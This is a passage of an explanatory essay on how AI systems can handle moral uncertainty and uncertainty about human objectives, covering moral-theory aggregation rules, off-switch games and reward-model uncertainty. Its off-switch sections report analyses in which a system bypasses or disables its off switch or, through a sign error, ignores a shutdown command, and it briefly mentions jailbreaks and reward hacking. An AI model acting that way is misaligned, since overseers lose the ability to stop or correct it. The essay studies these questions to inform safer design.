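In the example, B wins only because theory 2 gives A a score of −100. But we can multiply all of a theory's scores by the same positive number without changing its ranking of actions or the relative gaps between them, just as we can give temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we divide theory 2's scores by 20, A gets −5, its expected choiceworthiness rises to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and A wins. The two actions tie when theory 2 gives A −9. The rule therefore needs an exchange rate between the two theories' scores, and moral theories seldom include one.

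Gustafsson (2022) illustrated the problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* with two kinds of utilitarianism, one concerned with total well-being and the other with average well-being. If everyone in a population of 8 billion becomes one unit better off, the average rises by 1 and the total by 8 billion. If we treat a unit of each as equally important, the average view will count for almost nothing. Gustafsson thought any other exchange rate would be arbitrary.

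Carr surveyed several solutions in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. One, from Jacob Ross, is to find a case on which the theories agree and use it as a common unit. Suppose theories 1 and 2 agree on how bad it is to break a minor promise, and breaking one lowers an option's score by 0.5 points on theory 1's scale and 10 on theory 2's. Dividing theory 2's scores by 20 puts both theories on the same scale, which makes A the better choice. This method needs a case on which the theories agree, and there may be none for a theory that values only happiness and one that values only virtue.

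William MacAskill suggested that choiceworthiness might be a real quantity, like electric charge, which all theories describe on one scale. Gustafsson replied that there could then be two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice, but everything matters ten times as much on the second. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally well, so we would be replacing an arbitrary exchange rate with an arbitrary division of credence between the two versions.

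MacAskill and his co-authors allowed that some moral theories may not be comparable. They recommended expected choiceworthiness for theories that are. They recommended variance voting when each theory measures how much better one action is than another but has no common unit with the others. For theories that only rank actions, they recommended a voting method called the Borda rule. Critics had considered the lack of a common unit fatal to the project, but MacAskill and his co-authors replied that it only means using a different rule when less information is available.

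### Unlikely theories with extreme scores

Even with an agreed exchange rate, a very unlikely theory can determine the decision. If theory 2's credence falls to 1% but its score for A is −1,000, the expected choiceworthiness of A is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, almost the same as before. If theory 2 forbids A absolutely and we represent this as minus infinity, any credence in theory 2 above zero rules A out. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

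Letting an unlikely moral theory determine a choice is sometimes reasonable. People insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen, and a 10% chance that an act is terrible can be a good reason not to do it. But anyone could control a system that allows this by inventing a theory with enormous stakes and persuading the system to give it a tiny credence.

Variance voting prevents this, because in the two-action example theory 2 has the same influence whether its score for A is −100 or −1,000,000. But it would ignore a real difference between an action that might wrong one person and an action that might wrong a million. Fusing the theories by Dempster's rule, as AMULED does, can discount a theory's strong objection even further, by reducing the weight of a lone dissenting theory.

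### The defense of My Favourite Theory

My Favourite Theory avoids the problem of comparison because it doesn't use the size of the scores. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. They could reply to the objection that it ignores the stakes by saying that "higher stakes" has no clear meaning without a common unit.

A second objection is that the rule's verdict depends on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. Both require the killing, but her favorite theory is now the one that forbids it.

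Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two views count as versions of one theory only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues objected that this would leave real people with very little credence in any one theory. Someone might give 2% to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Under My Favourite Theory, that person would follow utilitarianism even when it conflicted with every version of prioritarianism. Gustafsson thought this objection assumed either that the versions of prioritarianism belong together or that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. If the versions belong together, My Favourite Theory can treat them as one theory. Doing whatever is most likely to be right can lead people through a cycle of choices that leaves them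 worse off.

In 2022 Gustafsson turned against the rule for a different reason. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60%. The choice they then face depends on which theory the argument supports.

| The new argument supports | Option | Value according to theory 1 | Value according to theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
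| Theory 1 | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory takes the risky option whichever theory the new argument supports. But if theory 1 is true, there is only a 60% chance that the argument supports it, so always taking the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option has a value of 4. The figures are the same if theory 2 is true. The rule therefore leads to a plan that is worse according to both theories, and we can see this without comparing value across them.

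The Borda rule and variance voting have the same problem if they consider only the options available at the time. Expected choiceworthiness avoids it as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, even if that rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson concluded that expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach. If so, the designers of an AI system should choose its exchange rates openly and keep them fixed across decisions.

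### Theories that only rank actions

Some theories may not measure choiceworthiness at all, and an average that includes such a theory has no meaning. MacAskill and colleagues gave the example of Kant's ethics, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They did not think it made sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second.

The Borda rule scores each option under each moral theory by the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it, then weights each score by the credence in that theory. In one of the book's examples, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that an acquittal will cause a deadly riot. Ordering a retrial would make a riot much less likely.

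| Decision | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontological theory (31%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Order a retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Acquit | −2 | 0 | 2 | −0.08 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the judge should convict a man the judge believes to be innocent, although theories with 65% of the credence rank conviction last. Under the Borda rule, the judge should order a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

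Many experts on voting prefer methods that always elect any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. MacAskill and colleagues rejected these methods because, unlike the Borda rule, they can respond to more credence in a theory by choosing an option that theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander has credence in five theories. When new arguments raise her credence in one of them from 1/16 to 1/4, a leading method of this kind switches from selecting heavier weapons for her soldiers to selecting the bombing of an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks lower.

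Carr objected that the Borda rule adds information that the moral theory doesn't contain. Suppose a theory ranks giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and ranks bombing a school last. The Borda scores are 2, 0 and −2, so the gap between the two donations is the same as the gap between the smaller donation and the bombing. Carr doubted that a theory deserves any credence if it gives no indication of how much worse the bombing is. A more plausible theory would treat some gaps as much larger than others without giving exact numbers.

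Carr proposed representing such a theory by a set of choiceworthiness functions, much as an imprecise credence is a set of probabilities. Suppose theory 2 implies only that A's score is between −5 and −100. The expected choiceworthiness of A then ranges from 0.4 to −9.1, while B stays at 0. A permissive rule allows any action that is best under at least one function in the set, so it allows both A and B. A cautious rule ranks actions by their lowest expected choiceworthiness, so it favors B.

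The main difficulty arises when two theories are both imprecise. Each is like a committee whose members give exact scores, and to calculate an average we have to pair members of one committee with members of the other. In Carr's example, one way of pairing them gives A an expected choiceworthiness of 4.5 against 1 for B in the first pair, and 0 against 2 in the second, so the permissive rule allows both actions. If we pair the members the other way, A scores higher in both pairs, by 2.5 to 1.5 and 2 to 1.5, so the rule allows only A. Neither theory determines which pairing is correct.

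We could include every possible pairing, but this can lose information about how the theories are related. Carr preferred to assign credences directly to claims about an action's true choiceworthiness, such as "this is fine", "this is wrong but not evil" and "this is monstrous", rather than to whole theories. We define these levels by comparison with one another, so there are no theories to pair. Carr described the improvement as conceptual rather than technical. A designer would still have to decide how far apart "wrong" and "monstrous" are.

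### Bogosian's proposal and later systems

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that AI systems should handle moral disagreement by combining these methods. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Merge all the theories that have a common unit into one, using their average scores weighted by credence.
2. Give Borda scores to the theories that only rank actions.
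3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) across a broad, representative set of actions.
4. Weight the results by credence, add them up and choose the action with the highest total.

Bogosian did not build or test such a system, but Takeshita and colleagues did. They trained three versions of a language model on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the theories equal weight because roughly equal shares of philosophers supported them in a survey. They asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined system with Delphi, a model trained on ordinary people's moral judgments. Takeshita and colleagues concluded that their system's answers agreed to some extent with common-sense morality and were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods.

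That is weak evidence for the procedure, because the models did not represent the theories well. The people who wrote the utilitarian examples judged the well-being of one person in each situation, not of everyone affected. The deontological model's score was the probability that an action was permissible, which does not show how serious a violation would be. A model that gave a white lie a 95% probability of being wrong and an act of violence an 80% probability would score the lie lower. MYCIN's numbers mixed probability and seriousness in a similar way. Takeshita and colleagues also found it hard to choose a representative set of actions for the third step, so they used only the actions under consideration. With two actions, this discards information about how much is at stake.

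In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) try to do without credences by letting the people responsible for a system rank the moral theories, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome of a plan, their method checks whether the plan broke a moral requirement that another plan was less likely to break. It then chooses the plan least likely to lead to such an outcome.

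In their test case, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and can steal some from his neighbor Carla. He has an 84% chance of dying if he waits for a delivery, but if he steals, he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. Stealing breaks the rule against theft in every outcome, so its chance of regret is 100%, compared with 84% for waiting. If neither the rule nor utilitarianism outranks the other, the method ranks waiting above stealing, even though expected deaths are 0.84 for waiting and 0.5 for stealing. Like My Favourite Theory, it can fail to account for how much worse one violation is than another.

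### Moral theories in reinforcement learning

The most informative experiments are in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agent a separate reward for each moral theory and tested two ways of combining them.

The first, Nash voting, gives each theory a limited budget of votes to use over a series of decisions. A separate part of the program casts each theory's votes and learns to use them to get the best results by that theory's standards. At every step, the agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The second method, variance voting, requires each theory's votes to match the future value actually expected under that theory.

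The experiments used four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In the simplest, the agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won regardless of the size of X, because each theory could use all its votes on one decision. When the agent faced two such decisions in a row with one supply of votes for both, it became somewhat sensitive to the stakes, since a theory could save votes for a more important case.

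Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with a single decision, although the earlier example with A and B suggests that it should not be. This is because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the agent might meet, which preserves the differences in stakes between them. Suppose X is equally often 2 or 10. If we rescale the scores separately in each case, the agent switches whenever utilitarianism has more than 50% credence. If we use the average variance for both cases, utilitarianism needs about 86% credence for the agent to switch when X is 2, but only 42% when X is 10.

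A second grid world tested whether the methods could compromise.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Switch it to a track with two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Neither theory ranks switching first, but it is a reasonable compromise when X is large. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the votes for the theory with more credence could always decide the outcome. It reached some compromises after training that hid from each side which theory it was facing. Variance voting often chose to switch. If X is 10 and we rescale the scores within that one decision, switching wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

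Ecoffet and Lehman exposed the weakness of variance voting by adding a "doomsday" button to the simplest world. Pressing it scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the deontological theory, so it is never the best action under either. But adding the button greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, which makes the gap between the other two actions look small. With X at 10 and the scores rescaled within the decision, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 50% to about 77%. At 60% credence, the agent would save the ten people if there were no button but let them die if there were one, even though it would never press it. Nash voting did not have this problem.

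No voting method can avoid every such flaw. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that unless one voter dictates the result, a method without randomness must sometimes violate one of two attractive conditions. One is that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the result. The other, the Pareto principle, is that a method should not choose an action if every theory ranks some other action above it. Ecoffet and Lehman proved that variance voting satisfies the Pareto principle, because each theory's weight is positive and the same for every action, so an action that scores higher than another on every theory also has a higher weighted total.

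These grid worlds are tiny, and the researchers wrote the moral scores themselves, so the experiments are most useful for exposing each rule's side effects. They do not show that an agent could recognize harm or deception in a realistic setting.

### Credences that depend on the action

The Pareto principle can fail if a theory's weight varies from one action to another. Szabo and Modgil (2025) nevertheless argued for such weights in *Accounting for Context*. Surveys of people's moral views usually describe simplified situations with known consequences. A real machine may lack the time or computing power to predict consequences, and Szabo and Modgil thought it should then rely less on theories that need predictions. They also discussed rules that fail in new situations, such as a ban on vehicles in a park when an ambulance has to enter.

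Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the other contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory whose only rule is to help people in immediate danger.

For each theory and each action, the designers choose a reliability between 0 and 1. The robot cannot predict well how long the blockade will last, so utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the left room. It gets 1 for the right room, and the deontological theory gets 1 for both. The robot multiplies each credence by the matching reliability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the left room, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and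 0.4.

Suppose utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the deontological theory scores the left room 0 and the right room 3. The expected choiceworthiness is then 0.13 for the left room and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences give 0.6 and 1.2, so the robot would have made the same choice without the adjustment.

The adjustment does change the choice in their second example. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in ordinary utilitarianism and 0.4 in a two-level version, under which it follows rules where there are any and calculates consequences elsewhere. The robot is now so limited that all its calculations have a reliability of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room, which comes from a rule about saving lives, has a reliability of 1.

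| | Left room: score | Left room: adjusted credence | Right room: score | Right room: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot chooses the right-hand room, although the left-hand room scores higher on both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which applies when all the theories strictly agree. Szabo and Modgil proved that such violations are possible under expected choiceworthiness whenever the adjustments can produce any set of credences.

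Szabo and Modgil saw the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. At the University of California, Berkeley, men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but women had the higher admission rate within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the rooms to men and women. The theory that gives low scores has most of the weight for the left room, and the theory that gives high scores has most of it for the right. Szabo and Modgil concluded that the violation showed the limits of methods that ignore context and was not necessarily a fault.

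The comparison with Berkeley could equally support the opposite conclusion. The departmental figures were a better guide there than the combined ones, which suggests that the robot should trust the theory-by-theory scores and choose the left room. The result also depends on where each theory sets its zero. If we add 10 to both of ordinary utilitarianism's scores, that theory still rates the left room one point higher, but the totals become 8.2 for the left room and 3.9 for the right. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding a constant would never change which room had the higher total. Rescaling the credences to sum to 1 also hides the fact that both theories' scores for the left room are unreliable, because it gives the same 2.2 as if both were reliable.

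Szabo and Modgil did not discuss expert systems, so any parallel is an inference. A fixed credence in a moral theory resembles the fixed weight on a MYCIN rule, which applied regardless of the program's other evidence. Heckerman and Horvitz's jelly-bean example showed that the right weight for a piece of evidence can depend on the other evidence, and Szabo and Modgil argued that the right weight for a theory's verdict can depend on the situation. But Bayesian networks derive these changing weights from one joint distribution, which keeps them consistent. In Szabo and Modgil's method, designers set a separate reliability for each theory and action, and nothing keeps these figures consistent with one another.

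One approach, modelled on a network, is to put the robot's doubt about the blockade into the scores and leave the credences alone. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the blockade will end soon, and that this would lower the left room's score by 2 on both theories. The expected scores for the left room are then −0.4 and 2.6, against 0 and 3 for the right. The right room now scores higher on both theories, and no paradox arises. This works because the doubt is about a fact. But when an ambulance reaches a park that bans vehicles, the robot may know all the facts and still be unsure whether the ban was meant to apply.

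## Uncertainty in objectives learned from people

A robot that is unsure whether a park's ban on vehicles covers ambulances could ask the people who wrote the ban. But AI researchers long treated the objective as known, so the systems they built had no reason to ask.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that in the 1980s the field accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but kept assuming that a system knew its objective perfectly. He thought that assumption might suit games and puzzles but not problems such as recommending a medical treatment, where a program does not start out knowing the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors or the insurer. Pathfinder's builders were a partial exception because they left the final choice to doctors and patients.

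The assumption is harmless if a system can never learn more about the objective. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a patient rating an outcome 80 or 40. It can use the average, 60, and choose the same actions as if it had kept both figures. Russell pointed out that this shortcut fails once the system can gather evidence about what people want. A program that stores only the 60 has no reason to ask the patient, even when the answer would change the treatment.

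### The off-switch game

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system share an objective that only the person knows at the start. The system has a credence in each possible objective and updates those credences as it observes what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzed a simple case. A system considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the system off. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

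act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the person knows what the action is worth and will stop it whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the system assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

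The benefit comes from the information in the person's decision. If lightning switched the system off 40% of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the system would do better to act at once.

A person's decision to switch a system off is more informative than a random shutdown caused by lightning, but people sometimes make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 expected from acting at once as long as e is below 40%. For a system that was 95% confident in the action, acting at once would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 9.5 − 10e, so an error rate of just 5% would cancel the advantage of waiting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the system should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the system's own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and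 colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

An overconfident system is therefore hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. In the group's simulations, a system that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value for the person, and the loss was greater when the system had more actions to choose from.

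*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result for a system that learns from a person's choices. If the person sometimes errs, the system will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the person's utility, rather than just a single best estimate like the 60 in the medical example.

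Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant had to infer the house plan from what its partner built. If it made the walls too high and the partner removed one block, it would remove the rest of the extra row. With a simulated partner, the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%, while the partner's building actions fell from 200 to 158. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant almost as helpful as an expert human.

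### When deference fails

The off-switch result assumes that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the person knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the last assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the AI system knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

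| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks, the person knows only the computer's version. The best policy is then to allow the code on a version 2 computer and stop it on a version 1 computer, which yields an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the system instead runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. A system trying to help a perfectly rational person should therefore sometimes bypass the off switch. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the system should ask less often when the person has more information. However, if the system can report everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without any loss.

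Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit. The person's decision was the system's only source of information, and a system with other sources might do best to disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

Deference can also fail when the true objective is missing from the set the system considers. Suppose an action would expose people's medical records, but the designers forgot privacy, so every objective in the set rates the action at +5 or +10. No objective in the set could explain a veto, so the system would treat a veto as a mistake and expect to lose by deferring. Further evidence would not help, because Bayes' theorem only moves credence among the objectives in the set. Bayesian networks have the same weakness when their builders leave out a consideration.

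*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is a fact about the person's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of the minus. The faulty system calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers the action whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. If θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the person. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the system.

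When Carey added a shutdown command that the system had to obey, the person's expected gain was 0.9. But this worked only if the system could not avoid situations in which someone could give the command. He argued that a shutdown button is for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the designers having described the possible objectives correctly. This is a strong argument against relying on uncertainty alone.

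Benavoli and colleagues proposed giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. They admitted that this priority would be hard to learn from people's choices, which suggests that designers would have to impose it. The Minecraft experiments do not answer Carey's objection either, because every goal in them was an arrangement of blocks and the program could always represent the true goal.

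### How a reward model scores answers

Chatbot developers commonly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues criticized RLHF for not encouraging a chatbot to remain uncertain about a user's goals. Because raters judge single replies, the training discourages the chatbot from asking clarifying questions.

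Most reward models use a logistic formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If there are many raters and 60% of them choose A, the gap settles near the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged.

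The same gap can come from different groups of people. Every rater might be unsure and choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of the raters might firmly prefer A while the other 40% firmly prefer B. Developers usually pool the votes without recording who cast them, so the model learns a gap of 0.41 either way.

Some raters may have no preference to report. Benavoli and colleagues pointed out that people sometimes find two options incomparable, for instance if one answer is kinder and the other more honest. If raters must choose anyway, they may choose differently on different days. They then look irrational in the data because the form had no option for "I can't compare these".

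The gap also leaves out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose each of the 60 people who choose A gains 1 unit from it and each of the 40 others loses 10. The total effect is 60 − 400 = −340 units. If each of the 60 instead gained 10 and each of the 40 lost 1, the total would be 600 − 40 = +560. The reward model scores A 0.41 higher in both cases because the votes are the same. A later user cannot recover the separate quantities from the score, as with MYCIN's certainty factors, which merged belief and utility.

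### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic version of this problem. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

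They used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the missing information about income, a rater's mistakes, or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. MacAskill and colleagues recommended a Borda rule for some moral theories, but here the rule is a side effect of the training formula. Ranking by Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

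Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are sometimes not enough to determine which answer has the higher average utility, so no method can fully solve the problem using comparisons alone. They stopped short of recommending that designers always follow the average, because a minority with extreme preferences could then have a dangerous amount of influence.

Their own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible utilities for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean and a variance, and another gives a probability for each of several utility levels. They tested both on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving the model the standard used for each pair.

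The method detected the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data, but only 53% with both together.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the predicted range to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For the version with several utility levels, the rate was 32.1% when they used each answer's average score, but 13.4% when they used the lowest 1% of its range.

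Suppose a harmful answer scores +6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 on both. The harmful answer has the higher average, 1 against 0, but its lowest score is −4, against 0 for the refusal. On ordinary prompts, the model using the cautious rule agreed with raters about helpfulness 66.2% of the time, only slightly less than the standard model's 68.2%.

The predicted range would remain even with unlimited comparisons, so it does not represent a lack of data. But it does not separate raters' mistakes from their differences in values, because hidden context includes both.

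### Ignorance, disagreement and noise

Researchers often measure ignorance with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task. The models' scores tend to differ where data are scarce and should converge as data accumulate. The table shows what an ensemble can and cannot detect.

| Votes for A | Score gap | Spread across the ensemble | A rater asked twice gives the same answer |
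|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | Wide | Unknown |
| 6,000 of 10,000, all raters unsure | 0.41 | Narrow | 52% of the time |
| 6,000 of 10,000, two firm groups | 0.41 | Narrow | Always |

The 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, the chance that an unsure rater picks A twice or B twice. The ensemble can distinguish the first row from the others, but the only way to distinguish the second from the third is to ask the same people the same question more than once.

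*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, states the assumption these methods usually make, that each answer has one fixed reward and all the randomness is in how people choose. Under this assumption, uncertainty about the reward is only a lack of knowledge. If two groups firmly disagree, a method built on it will become increasingly certain of a compromise score that may describe neither group.

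*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ignorance by the spread across an ensemble, separately from the variation among human ratings, and uses both to lower a system's confidence in an action. But the method treats the ratings as noisy readings of a single reward, so it does not separate noise in the ratings from real disagreement among raters.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that assigns a probability to each level on a rating scale. The paper describes a wide spread as a sign of both low model confidence and conflicting preferences. A user who sees only the spread cannot tell which of the two it reflects.

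The difference matters when a system chooses what to ask. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods that ask about the pairs where their uncertainty is greatest. With simulated answers from one consistent rater, the paper's new method matched or beat the others on most of 12 tasks. With real answers from a crowd, none of the methods did better than asking questions at random. The researchers suspected that the raters had conflicting preferences. If so, the methods may have asked about pairs where more answers could not remove the uncertainty.

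### Learning the spread of human judgments

If a model predicts a mean and a variance and learns only from comparisons, the absolute size of the spread also has no meaning. Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's and both have a standard deviation of 2.8. The model then predicts that 60% of people will choose A. It makes the same prediction if the gap is 10 and the standard deviations are 28. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons can never distinguish such cases. The percentages that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden context are unaffected because they are ratios.

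Fang and colleagues solved it by adding two rough labels to each answer, one for whether it passes a low threshold of quality and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its estimated quality must have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the chance of passing the first is 98% instead, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is only about 1.

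They tested the idea on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. After training on one of them, a standard reward model chose the better answer 71.7% of the time on a common benchmark, and a mean-and-variance model without the labels scored 73.2%. The versions with labels scored 78.4% to 82.1%. But one version that scored 80.4% on this benchmark scored 58.2% on another, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%.

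The labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges. They gave the new method information about quality that the standard model lacked, which may partly explain why the new method was more accurate. It is unclear whether a spread learned from artificial judges matches the disagreement among people.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares its model's predictions with human ratings from a dataset in which several people rated the same answers from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings. A mean and a variance describe such a split poorly, because the mean can be 2 even when nobody gave a 2.

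Their model produces a set of scores much as image generators produce pictures, by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have several peaks. For helpfulness, the distributions had separate peaks for 63.2% of the answers with both low and high ratings, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. The model had therefore learned something about where people disagree, but it also predicted many splits where they nearly agreed.

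The spread also helped identify unreliable decisions. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of comparisons about which the model was least certain, its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. Accuracy also rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. People's values do not determine whether a proof or a program is correct, so the spread on those tasks probably reflects the model's ignorance. So the same distribution seems to represent disagreement on some questions and ignorance on others.

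### Modeling groups of raters

Another approach is to learn different people's preferences separately instead of learning one distribution for everybody. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains a 2025 method called low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few shared reward functions and represents each rater's preferences as a weighted mix of them. Suppose one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, and an answer scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give it 2.6, while a rater with those weights reversed would give it 1.4.

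The method can learn the weights only if the data show which choices came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that several existing methods depend on rater identities, which anonymous data do not provide. Missing identities are also a problem for developers who want a single policy for everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work showing that, under certain conditions, the best single policy maximizes the average reward across types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing each rater's identity or type.

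Knowing who disagrees does not explain why they disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values as possible causes. A clearer question might remove disagreement caused by ambiguous wording, but not disagreement caused by different values. According to the paper, a method can also model many preferences and still lose that diversity if it then selects one acceptable answer as the target for everyone.

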